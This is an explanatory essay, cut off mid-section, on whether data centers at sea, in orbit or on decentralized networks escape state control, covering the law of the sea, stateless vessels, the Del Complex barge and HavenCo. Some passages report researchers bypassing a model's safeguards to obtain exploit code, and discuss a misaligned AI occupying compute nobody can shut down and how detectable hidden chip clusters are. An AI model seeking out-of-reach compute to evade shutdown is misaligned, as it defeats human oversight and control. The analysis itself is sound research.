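# Computing beyond national territory: data centers at sea and in orbit, and decentralized compute networks

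## What it means for a computer to be beyond a state's reach

Computing beyond national territory means running data centers, or spreading their work, so that no single government has all the machines on its territory. The three proposed approaches are to put data centers on ships and platforms at sea, to put them on satellites in orbit, and to spread the work across computers in many countries, rented through open markets. Every machine in such a market is still on some state's territory.

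The idea is older than the AI boom. HavenCo, founded in 2000, sold web hosting from a wartime fort off the English coast and offered its customers distance from governments. The idea matters more now because AI models need a great deal of compute, meaning processing hardware and the capacity it provides. They need it first for training, which builds a model from data, and then for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers or actions, so anyone who can switch off the compute can stop the model from running.

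Much of the commercial interest in data centers at sea and in orbit concerns cooling and electricity. Some people, though, want computers that no government can switch off. Others fear that criminals, hostile states or an AI system acting against human interests could use such computers.

### The three powers of a state

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a handbook on international law, lists them as the powers to prescribe (make law that applies to people and conduct), to adjudicate (bring people or things before its courts) and to enforce (compel compliance or punish noncompliance).

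If an American engineer rents a server in Lisbon and uses it to defraud pensioners in Ohio, US law applies because the engineer is American and the harm occurred in Ohio, and a US court can hear the case. But FBI agents may not enter the building in Lisbon and seize the server unless Portugal agrees. International law treats an arrest or investigation on another state's territory without consent as an infringement of that state's sovereignty. The United States also may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even when the court has authority over the parties. On its own, it can wait for the engineer to fly home or seize any money the engineer keeps in American banks.

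The first two powers reach far beyond a state's borders. Besides nationality and effects at home, a state may base its rules on the nationality of the victim, on a threat to its own vital interests, or on the short list of crimes, piracy among them, that any state may prosecute. But American courts presume that a statute stops at the border unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and in 2014 the Supreme Court refused to let a multinational be sued in a place where it was not "essentially at home" over wrongs that a foreign subsidiary had allegedly committed entirely overseas. The larger gap, though, is between judging and enforcing. In 1911, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may punish harm that someone causes from outside "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power." The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal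 Law* (2016) notes that many American criminal laws apply abroad, but that investigators in another country need at least the acquiescence of its authorities.

A government can narrow this gap if it controls a company, because it can enforce an order at home that takes effect elsewhere. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected data on 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment value. They call this an initial estimate from public data. If it is roughly right, the US government may be able to influence about half of that investment without sending anyone abroad. According to an earlier version of the paper, whether a government's claim gives it actual control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

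### Four claims that people run together

Discussions of offshore and orbital computing often confuse four claims: that no state owns the place, that no state's law applies there, that no state can enforce its law there, and that no state would bother. For example, in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma, an advocate for AI governance, moves from the treaty rule that no nation may claim territory in space to a "legal vacuum", and then to "Legal Ghost Ships", orbital servers beyond any subpoena that governments cannot easily shut down, sanction or inspect. Yet he also accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over a SpaceX satellite, so by his own account at least one state has authority over the server. The company that runs it also has offices on the ground.

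The first claim is true of outer space and the high seas (the waters beyond every state's exclusive economic zone), but the second does not follow from it. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that international law does not stop the United States from governing its own citizens on the high seas, so long as it respects the rights of other nations. The law is less settled closer to shore. Coastal states control resources and many installations out to 200 nautical miles. But *Computing at Sea* (2026), a technical survey of floating data centers, describes their jurisdiction over computers in the water itself as untested in most countries, so operators take a risk if they assume it does not exist.

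The third claim concerns practical ability, which does not always match legal authority. American police cannot reach a server in a country that refuses all cooperation with Washington, even though the server is on a state's territory and fully subject to its laws. A state with no legal authority over a facility at sea may still be able to sink it. The fourth claim describes many small illegal websites, which survive because nobody has found them worth the trouble of shutting down. That protection lasts only while a facility stays unimportant, so it is of little use to anyone who hopes to host something powerful.

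Here, a computer is beyond reach when no state has the practical ability to stop or seize it, whether by force or through whatever it depends on. Leaving every state's territory does not obviously help, and may make the computer easier to stop or seize. The rule that keeps foreign police out of a building in Lisbon exists to protect Portugal. Outside any state's territory, the owner needs some other state to object on the owner's behalf. For ships and satellites, that is normally the state that registered them.

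### The four targets, and the order of June 2026

A state that wants to stop a computer has four possible targets. It can seize, unplug or destroy the hardware. It can arrest or fine the people who own and run it, or order them to act. It can target the suppliers, since a data center needs chips, spare parts and power, and one at sea or in orbit also needs boats or rockets. Finally, it can target the links and customers, meaning the cables, ground stations, payment services and users without which a working computer earns nothing and affects nobody. Acting against one of the four may be enough. Distance protects the hardware much more than it protects the other three.

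In June 2026 the US government got two of the world's most capable AI models shut down solely by sending an order to the company that ran them. Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the company received an export control directive suspending access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*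 (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic complied but objected that weaker models already on the market could do the same, and that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute.

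Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its compute for testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the interruption lasted 18 days and that it was unclear which changes had resolved the Commerce Department's concern about foreign nationals.

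No official had to touch a machine, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The letter would have worked just as well if the chips had been on a barge or in orbit, because the people who could disable the models were answerable to the American government. The episode is weaker evidence about operators who intend to disobey, because Anthropic had a business to protect and complied the same day. A government facing a venture built to defy it would have to try the other targets.

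### Who wants computers out of reach, and who fears them

Advocates of decentralized AI, who want models to run on networks that no company or government controls, took the order as proof of their case. The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* collected their reactions. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, said that people have access to AI only at the whim of large companies and the government. Illia Polosukhin, co-founder of the blockchain project NEAR, said the order showed that Washington could ban any American internet product. He proposes running inference on a permissionless network, where anyone can offer or rent machines without a central operator's approval. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas inside a processor, would hide users' data from the machines' owners but reduce performance by a few percent. The token of Bittensor,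 a decentralized AI network, rose by as much as 30 percent within 12 hours of the shutdown but had lost most of that gain a week later.

Token prices measure enthusiasm for such networks, not their ability to do the work, and some of the sharpest doubts about that ability come from inside the industry. Jesus Rodriguez, founder of the crypto data firm Sentora, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralized models and the leading laboratories had widened. Haseeb Qureshi of the venture firm Dragonfly pointed to the overhead of coordinating scattered machines over the public internet and to the laboratories' expensive private datasets. He expects crypto networks to be useful for the narrower task of running existing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The June order was so effective because one company could withdraw the model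 from everybody, and even this narrower use would remove that ability. Qureshi was uneasy about that prospect too: "I don't want North Korea to have Mythos."

Brian Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst, had described a similar fear three years earlier in *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), which compared AI to offshore finance. He imagined a firm that wants to flood a neighboring country's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He added that shipowners register huge, easily tracked ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules, and reasoned that software would be even harder to pin down.

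Every part of Nussbaum's scheme is inside some state. His firm exploits differences between states' laws and the slowness of cooperation among police forces, so it doesn't need computers at sea or in orbit. The shipping comparison is also limited, because flags of convenience show that owners can escape costly regulation, not that they could keep a ship from a navy determined to take it.

Another group worries about AI systems themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would place large data centers under international monitoring, and hidden clusters of chips would undermine it. A related fear is that a misaligned AI, one pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might rent or occupy compute that nobody could shut down.

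### The escape argument in five premises

Supporters and critics alike rely on a chain of reasoning that they seldom write out in full:

1. There are places or networks that no state owns.
2. No state has legal authority there.
3. No state can stop a facility there through its hardware, its people, its suppliers, or its links and customers.
4. The facility can keep running without things that states control.
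5. It is large enough to matter.

The argument can survive without the second premise, because a computer can be subject to a great deal of law and still be out of reach. It depends mostly on the third premise, which covers every state and all four targets, so one government with one workable method is enough to disprove it. A defender can make the weaker claim that the facility is safe from some states, or that those able to stop it would choose not to. Both may be true, but then the facility's safety depends on government policy.

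The third and fourth premises both concern the facility's suppliers. The third is about whether a state can cut them off, and the fourth is about whether the facility would survive if it did. If a ship carried a year of fuel and spare chips, a state might be able to cut off its suppliers, but the ship might still keep running for that year.

The fifth premise conflicts with the others because a larger facility needs more supplies and is easier to find. Judging how serious the conflict is requires a rough idea of the sizes involved.

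### A yardstick of scale

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the processor at the center of its 2026 AI systems, is the chip to measure by. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its reported power rating as 2.3 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle draws, up from 1.8. Seventy-two of them fill one rack, a cabinet roughly the size of a large refrigerator. NVIDIA uses 227 kilowatts as the rack's thermal design power at its highest setting. This is a ceiling for planning power and cooling, and real workloads often draw less. In inference tests, NVIDIA provisioned 136 kilowatts per rack, or 101 with software that shifts unused power between racks.

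The largest data centers are the campuses where frontier developers train and run their models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 is next, at about 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

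| Unit | Power, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU | about 2.3 kW | Tom's Hardware |
| One rack of 72 | up to 227 kW | NVIDIA |
| One frontier campus | about 1,037,000 kW | Epoch AI |

NVIDIA calculates that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other overheads. This assumes that power is managed to keep the racks below their maximum draw. At the full 227 kilowatts per rack, the racks alone would need 126 megawatts. One megawatt delivered to the hardware can run four racks at full power, and New Carlisle's supply would run more than 4,500.

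*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, estimates how easily clusters of different sizes could be found, measuring them against the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. It rates a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s as easy to find and one of 10,000 as probably easy. It is unclear whether a cluster of 1,000 would be easy to find, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. One Rubin rack matches about 290 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the equivalent of 1,000 H100s now fits in four racks drawing less than a megawatt, about a thousandth of New Carlisle's power.

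Whether a thousandth is enough depends on the job. Four racks could not train a frontier model as fast as a campus could. Running a trained model is far less demanding. A single rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, and a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes.

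## Whose law applies to a ship, a platform or a seabed installation

The high seas belong to no state, so the first premise of the escape argument is true there. The second premise, that no state has legal authority there, is mostly false. How much authority states have depends on whether the computer is in a ship, on a platform or on the seabed.

Both answers come largely from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which divides the ocean into zones (United Nations, 1982) and took effect in 1994. The United States has not ratified it but observes most of it, including the rules discussed here, as customary law, according to Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas*, an explainer on an American tanker seizure. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe they have to.

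### From the coast to the high seas

The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from the coast, normally measured from the low-water line. The coastal state has sovereignty over this water, the air above it and the seabed below, much as it does on land. Foreign ships have a right to cross it, called innocent passage, but their passage must be "continuous and expeditious". They may stop only as part of ordinary navigation, in an emergency or to help others. Underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag. Mooring a data center does not qualify as passage, so it requires the coastal state's permission, as constructing a building on shore would.

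The exclusive economic zone extends from the edge of the territorial sea out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometers) from the coast. In this zone the coastal state has specific rights rather than full sovereignty. Article 56 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives it rights over natural resources and over "the production of energy from the water, currents and winds". Article 60 adds "the exclusive right to construct and to authorize and regulate" artificial islands, as well as installations that serve "economic purposes". A commercial data center on a platform clearly serves an economic purpose, so the coastal state decides whether to allow it and can apply its customs, tax, health, safety and immigration laws on board.

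Article 60 covers every artificial island, but other installations only if they have an economic purpose or may interfere with the coastal state's rights. During the negotiations, several delegations, many of them African, asked for control over installations of every kind, including military ones, but the conference did not adopt their proposals. A foreign navy's computing platform or a non-commercial one might therefore fall outside the article. Under Article 59, states are to settle conflicts over rights that the treaty does not assign "on the basis of equity" and in light of the circumstances, which gives an operator little to plan with.

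All states are free to navigate and lay cables in the exclusive economic zone, so a ship full of servers may sail through it. Stopping there for years to sell computing is harder to defend as navigation.

The continental shelf is the seabed and what lies under it. Every coastal state's shelf extends at least 200 nautical miles unless a neighbor's begins sooner. Where the continent's underwater edge continues further, the state may claim a shelf out to 350 nautical miles, or to 100 nautical miles past the line where the water reaches 2,500 meters deep. Article 80 applies the rules of Article 60 to installations on the shelf, and Article 81 gives the coastal state control of drilling there "for all purposes". But the state's rights over the seabed do not change the legal status of the water above.

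A sealed data center resting on the seabed 300 nautical miles from a country with a wide continental shelf would therefore need that country's permission, while a barge drifting directly above it would not. *Floating sovereign tech island paradises* (McDonough Monroy, 2023), an analysis by a doctoral fellow at Ghent University's Maritime Institute, makes the same point about floating islands. The barge's owner would need consent, though, to drill moorings into the shelf.

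The high seas lie beyond the exclusive economic zones, and under Article 89 no state can validly claim sovereignty over them. Article 87 lists what states are free to do there, including "to construct artificial islands and other installations permitted under international law". This requires no coastal state's permission unless the structure stands on that state's continental shelf. The deep seabed lies beyond the continental shelves. The treaty's preamble calls it the "common heritage of mankind", and no coastal state's permission applies there.

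The freedoms of the high seas belong to states. Article 87 opens the high seas "to all States", and Article 90 gives every state the right to sail ships under its flag. A company gets these freedoms through a state, which has duties of its own.

### Ships, platforms and nodes that steer themselves

Under Article 91, ships "have the nationality of the State whose flag they are entitled to fly", and there must be a "genuine link" between the ship and that state, although flags of convenience show how weak the link can be. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag and, with a few exceptions, places it under the flag state's "exclusive jurisdiction on the high seas". In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship, which includes keeping a register, having surveyors inspect the ship and ensuring that qualified officers are in charge.

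Under exclusive jurisdiction, a ship must obey its flag state's law, and other states generally may not interfere with it. Just Security explains that if an American ship were suspected of illegal fishing on the high seas, only the United States could board it or arrest anyone, or let another state do so. A government that thinks a flag state is neglecting its duties may report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate. If the flag state investigates but takes no further action, Article 94 does not give the complaining government a right to board.

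A fixed platform has no flag. Within 200 nautical miles, or on the continental shelf, the coastal state has jurisdiction over it, as a flag state does over a ship. Beyond both, the treaty provides little guidance. McDonough Monroy argues that an installation on the high seas remains under the jurisdiction of the state that deploys it, and infers this from Articles 208 and 214. Those articles deal with pollution from seabed activities, so the inference is weak. Article 109, on unauthorized broadcasting, lists "the State of registry of the installation" among the states that may prosecute, which suggests the drafters assumed that an installation at sea would be linked to a state.

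McDonough Monroy points out that the treaty provides for stateless ships but not for stateless artificial islands. Leaving a platform unregistered to exploit this gap would be risky. Article 92, the rule that keeps foreign warships away, protects ships, so the platform would lack that protection, and no state would have an obvious right to complain if somebody towed it away.

Building an island does not create territory either. Under Article 60, artificial islands do not have the legal status of islands and "have no territorial sea of their own." They don't become states, and no government has recognized Sealand, the wartime fort that housed HavenCo, as one.

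The hardest thing to classify is an untethered floating computer that steers itself and carries no crew, such as the wave-powered nodes that the American company Panthalassa is developing. The Convention does not define "ship". McDonough Monroy suggests that a floating data center might count as one if it can navigate, alone or with help from other vessels. But Article 94 requires every ship to be "in the charge of a master and officers", and a node with nobody on board cannot meet that requirement in its ordinary sense. A flag state could treat an operator on shore as the master, but it is unsettled whether other states would have to accept this.

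"Installation" is also an awkward label for the node, because the rules in Article 60 suit structures that stay in place. Builders must give notice of construction, owners must remove disused structures, and the coastal state may set a safety zone of up to 500 meters around each one. The treaty has a separate part for scientific equipment, but it does not obviously cover a machine that sells AI services.

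Whether a wave-powered node counts as a ship matters less in the exclusive economic zone, because the coastal state controls energy production from the water there. It matters a great deal on the high seas, where a node that is a ship needs a flag and gets the protection that comes with one. An owner who insists that the node is not a ship to avoid registering it can no longer argue that foreign warships must leave it alone.

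### Vessels without nationality

A vessel can be stateless because its owner never registered it, or because the state whose flag it claims denies having registered it. It can also be stateless if the evidence of its nationality conflicts, for example when the ship shows signs of one registration and its master claims another. Under Article 92, other states may also treat a ship that switches between two flags for convenience as having no nationality.

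Warships may not normally board foreign ships on the high seas. Article 110 makes exceptions where there is "reasonable ground for suspecting" piracy, slave trading, certain unauthorized broadcasting, or that the ship "is without nationality". A warship may also board a ship suspected of sharing its nationality while flying a foreign flag or hiding its flag. An officer first checks the ship's papers, and if suspicion remains, the boarding party may search further, "with all possible consideration". In practice, according to Just Security, the warship's government then contacts the state whose nationality the ship claims, and if that state denies the claim, the ship counts as stateless. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation.

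Any state's warship may board a stateless vessel, but the treaty does not settle what may happen next. Article 105 expressly lets every state seize a pirate ship and arrest the people on board, and Article 109 lets certain states arrest unauthorized broadcasters and seize their equipment. Article 110 contains no such power over a ship that is merely stateless.

States have taken two approaches to this gap in the law, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the "Any State Theory" and the "Nexus State Theory". Under the first, any state may treat a ship without a flag as one of its own, seize it and apply its own laws on board. Under the second, the lack of a flag removes an obstacle but doesn't itself give a state authority over the ship, so the seizing state also needs a connection to the case, such as the nationality of the owners or crew. Just Security considers both positions legally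 supportable while states remain divided, but defends the American practice of following the first.

An early authority for the first view is *Molvan v. Attorney General for Palestine* (1948). The British navy had intercepted a ship on the high seas as it carried Jewish immigrants to Palestine, and the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British-ruled territories, upheld the ship's forfeiture. It reasoned that freedom of the sea belongs to ships that fly a state's flag, and a ship without one "enjoys no protection whatsoever". In *United States v. Marino-Garcia* (1982), a drug case, an American appeals court called vessels without nationality "international pariahs" and "floating sanctuaries from authority".

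The leading recent American decision, *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa*, also concerns drugs. Johvanny Aybar-Ulloa was convicted of trafficking aboard a stateless vessel in international waters. In 2021 the full US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the conviction and held that the United States could prosecute traffickers found on a stateless vessel as if it had found them on an American one (summary in Justia, *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa*, 2021). The case had divided an earlier panel of the court. According to the summary in the CML CMI Database of maritime cases, a dissent argued that sailing without a flag is not a crime that every state may punish, and that applying American law to a crew with no connection to the United States amounts to extending American sovereignty over the high seas. The court withdrew the panel's opinion and the dissent when it agreed to rehear the case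 (First Circuit, *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa*, 2020).

*Aybar-Ulloa* left open which vessels are stateless. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Reyes-Valdivia*, the master had claimed Costa Rican registration, which Costa Rica could neither confirm nor deny. The defendants argued that a vessel could be "without nationality" under the American drug statute and still not be stateless under international law. A panel sided with them in 2022. The full court vacated that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and in 2023 it upheld the convictions on grounds specific to the record, without resolving the larger question.

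A Greek court reached the opposite result in a case over the *Adriana*, a trawler that sank off Greece in June 2023 while carrying an estimated 700 migrants from Libya toward Italy. Only 104 people survived, and Greek prosecutors charged nine of them, all Egyptians, with smuggling and causing the wreck. The court acquitted them of smuggling and dismissed the shipwreck charge for lack of jurisdiction, although the trawler appeared to have no registration anywhere (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The public prosecutor had recommended dismissal because the ship sank in international waters (Euronews, 2024). The Media Line's *Greek Court Dismisses Charges Against Egyptians in Deadly Shipwreck Case* adds that the case involved neither Greek citizens nor a Greek-flagged vessel.

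That is the sort of connection the narrower theory requires. But the *Adriana* decision came from a trial court, and Greece had not seized the vessel, so it is weaker authority than the American appeals rulings. Those rulings are also limited, because they concern drug trafficking, which all states are expected to help suppress under Article 108, and they apply a statute written for that crime. Even under the "Any State" theory, a government can prosecute someone only if a stateless data center has broken one of that government's own laws.

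Legal writers are also divided over the seizure of stateless ships. Rodriguez (2026), in *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?*, defends it on the ground that it violates no state's right of navigation. He adds that if statelessness made ships untouchable, owners could avoid accountability simply by shedding their flags. He also quotes another maritime lawyer, H. Edwin Anderson III, who replies that a seizure without a connection or an urgent reason may still be illegitimate, even when no state has standing to object. During Operation Sophia, which ended in 2020, the European Union went beyond seizure and destroyed stateless smuggling boats in the Mediterranean. Coventry, in *Seizing stateless smuggling vessels on the Mediterranean high seas*, finds no strong basis for this in either treaty the EU relied on, although ambiguous wording in one, a protocol on migrant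 smuggling, leaves room for some claims. The dispute resumed when the United States seized the tanker *Skipper* in December 2025. *Stretching the Law of the Sea*, published by TRT World Research Centre, the think tank of Turkey's state broadcaster, accepts that the boarding may have been lawful but objects to the forfeiture.

Rodriguez qualifies his position by saying that the boarding state must respect the crew's rights and, if neither crew nor cargo is involved in crime, should hold the vessel only until the owner obtains a valid registration. Owners who had deliberately left a lawful data center stateless could then recover it by registering it.

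### The Del Complex barge

At the end of October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government when they were training powerful models. That week Del Complex, which advertised itself as an AI research company, announced a plan to avoid this requirement with its BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge in international waters that would carry 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and its own security force. Del Complex said each barge would be a "sovereign nation state". The announcement drew more than two million views on X, and several technology outlets reported it as a serious plan.

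The barge was an art project. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* showed within days that Del Complex was not a real AI company and that the vessel was fake. Del Complex's website described an "alternate reality corporation", showed AI-generated pictures of staff, and sold digital collectibles. Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer who listed himself as a Del Complex researcher, answered Vice's questions in character. According to Techopedia, the images of the platform were reworked photographs of the *Estrella del Mar III*, a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for the Dominican Republic.

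The proposal's engineering was also imprecise. Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* put the power needed at around 100 megawatts, far more than solar panels on such a barge could supply. That figure fits 10,000 servers with eight chips each. But 10,000 single H100s draw about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers, and about 35 of NVIDIA's Rubin racks would now match them. A barge could carry equipment on that scale, so the legal claims are worth examining even though the vessel never existed.

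Del Complex's boldest claim was statehood for the barge, for which it cited the Convention and the Montevideo Convention of 1933. The latter lists four criteria for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. According to TechRadar's *The first AI nation*, the company counted its staff and guards as the population and offered a charter that the barge's operators and their corporate partners could amend.

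The obvious problem is territory. A barge is either a ship, which needs a state's flag, or a structure, which cannot generate territory, and no one can claim sovereignty over the water around it. McDonough Monroy, who analyzed the project as a real one, concedes that general international law, and not only the law of the sea, governs the creation of states, but he still finds that both the treaty and state practice rule the project out.

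Suppose the barge is an ordinary vessel with a valid flag, more than 200 nautical miles from any coast. The flag state's law applies on board, and that state can inspect the barge, order it to stop work or invite another navy to board. Other governments acting alone have few options. They can't board merely because the barge has broken their AI rules, and a sanctions listing would not help. *Interceptions in the high seas*, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, argues that one state's sanctions give it no jurisdiction over a ship on the high seas. The barge could lose this protection if its private army attacked another ship. Under Article 101, illegal violence for private ends by a private ship's crew against another ship on the high seas is piracy, and every state may seize a pirate ship.

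Without a flag, the barge is open to boarding by any warship. McDonough Monroy writes that every state could then enforce its laws on it, but this is true only under the "Any State" theory. A narrower theory requires the state to have a connection to the vessel. The dispute makes little difference for Del Complex, because the United States follows the "Any State" theory and, since TechRadar described the company as American, would have a connection under the narrower one too. Governments with no tie to the barge would have to decide which theory to follow.

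Within 200 nautical miles of the coast, jurisdiction depends largely on whether the barge moves. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* described platforms that could become semi-permanent installations. A barge moored in one place to sell computing looks like an installation with an economic purpose, which would put it under the coastal state's exclusive jurisdiction whatever flag it flew. The owner could argue that it is a ship at anchor and has freedom of navigation. That argument would be stronger if the barge kept moving, unless it drew energy from the sea. Taking down the flag would expose the barge to boarding, because the right to board stateless vessels also applies in the exclusive economic zone.

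The people involved keep their nationality under all of these positions. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's manual on maritime crime, which Rodriguez quotes, notes that the home states of people aboard a stateless vessel keep jurisdiction over them. Those states may also object if the boarding state mistreats them. Nationality can also give a state jurisdiction over crew on flagged ships. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 allows criminal proceedings against the master in either the flag state or the master's own country.

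The same is true of owners, who don't have to go to sea. Data Center Dynamics reported that, after Vice published its article, Crispin insisted that Del Complex was "a legally recognized corporation". If the barge had been real and its operation had broken American law, an American court could have ordered that corporation to switch off the machines and punished its officers if they refused. The court would not have had to decide whether the barge was a ship.

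## HavenCo and the seasteads: what happened to those who tried

Unlike the Del Complex barge, HavenCo's platform and servers were real. The fullest history of the company is law professor Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), which draws on unsealed British government files, company documents and the founders' talks.

### The fort that Britain left alone

Britain built Roughs Tower, the fort now called Sealand, as an antiaircraft platform and towed it into the North Sea in February 1942. Its deck measures 120 feet by 50 and stands on two concrete legs about seven miles from the port of Felixstowe. Around 120 men lived inside the legs during the war. The government abandoned the fort in 1948.

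Roy Bates, a former army major, ran a pirate radio station from another fort closer to shore. That fort was inside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles, and in November 1966 a court fined him £100 for broadcasting without a license. At Christmas he moved out to Roughs Tower. His first occupation ended after 17 days because he had left his men with three days' food, but he was back by April 1967, and his family used petrol bombs to fight off a rival station. Officials offered him about £5,000 to leave, with Royal Marines standing by to occupy the fort once he had gone, but he asked for £90,000. On September 2, 1967, he declared Roughs Tower an independent principality and himself its prince.

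The government's lawyers thought that British criminal law applied to British citizens on the fort, and a case in 1968 tested this. Bates's son Michael had fired a pistol across the bow of a ship servicing a nearby buoy, and prosecutors charged him and his father under the Firearms Act. In October the court held that it had no jurisdiction, because the fort was neither a ship nor within the three-mile limit, and Parliament had not extended the act any further.

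Grimmelmann shows that the ruling was much narrower than the proof of independence Sealand's supporters have taken it to be. The judge said Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to carry a gun with intent to endanger life in Istanbul or Buenos Aires, but it had not done so. Parliament could therefore have closed the gap with a short statute, and officials drafted one.

On November 5, 1968, a meeting at the Cabinet Office concluded that Bates was doing "no actual harm, so far as was known", and that nothing justified using force or passing a special law. The Ministry of Defence had plans to retake the fort with a frigate or two helicopters but never carried them out, though it was still planning for a possible reoccupation in 1983. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles, which put the fort inside them. It has since maintained that Sealand is under its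 jurisdiction but has not tried to remove the family.

Because Britain stayed out, people on the fort could not count on its protection either. In August 1978 a group linked to a German business partner seized the fort and held Michael Bates for several days. His father retook it in a dawn helicopter raid and imprisoned one of the group, a German lawyer, for about six weeks. When West Germany protested, Britain replied that the lawyer was being held outside British jurisdiction.

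Sealand's flag did not protect an American radio operator who registered a ship there in 1988 and began broadcasting from it off Long Island. The US government obtained and served a restraining order within three days. The case is weak evidence of what the flag is worth, though, because he had also registered the ship in Maine, and the court treated it as American.

### What HavenCo promised and what it built

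Two American programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met at a cryptography conference in Anguilla in 1998. Both wanted to create a data haven, a place with good computers and permissive laws where people could store data that was illegal at home. They belonged to the cypherpunks, a loose movement of libertarians who hoped that encryption would make government controls on speech unenforceable.

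Anguilla disappointed the group because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court could order a company to close. In a later talk, Lackey recalled that they had rented a house from a government official's brother, but then the other party won power and their work permits became invalid. He said they also rejected the idea of putting servers on a barge full of toxic waste, which no government could attack without causing an environmental disaster. They found Sealand in a book called *How to Start Your Own Country*.

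HavenCo's business plan projected revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year and a stock market flotation that would value the company at $500 million. The Bates family would receive shares and large cash payments. Customers could store almost anything except child pornography, and could not send spam, hack other computers or launder drug money. HavenCo expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records beyond the reach of subpoenas.

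The company also promised strong physical security. Four guards with heavy machine guns would be on duty, and the server rooms would be filled with nitrogen so that nobody could enter without breathing equipment. Network links would run to several countries, with satellite as a backup. If an attacker got through, staff would switch off the servers and perhaps destroy them, which would keep customers' data secret but take their sites offline. Investors heard that, as a fallback, HavenCo could accept British law and operate as an ordinary British hosting company.

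HavenCo launched in June 2000 with a *Wired* cover story and worldwide press coverage. In *HavenCo*, presented at a hacker conference in Las Vegas three years later, Lackey (2003) revealed how little had been built. The company had five racks, mostly empty, in an upper room, although visitors had heard that racks of machines filled the lower part of one of the fort's legs. The nitrogen did not exist. Except during press visits, the fort usually held one or two people, often including Lackey, who lived there to save money.

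The main network circuit was not ready at launch, so HavenCo relied on a consumer satellite terminal at 128 kilobits per second, about as fast as a good home connection at the time. In January 2001 it began using circuits totaling 8 megabits per second from London to a building in Felixstowe, with an improvised Wi-Fi link across the water to Sealand. If equipment on shore failed, someone might have to take a boat to restart it. Then Winstar, which supplied the circuits, went bankrupt, and Sealand lost its connection. HavenCo restored service by satellite within a week, but it was slow, and many customers left. Attacks that flooded the network with traffic sometimes took customers offline for days.

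HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them online casinos. Its cheapest hosting plan in 2001 cost $750 a month, and Lackey put its prices at roughly ten times those of comparable hosting on land. The company covered its day-to-day cash costs in the summer of 2001, but only because it was not paying salaries.

### The hosts take over

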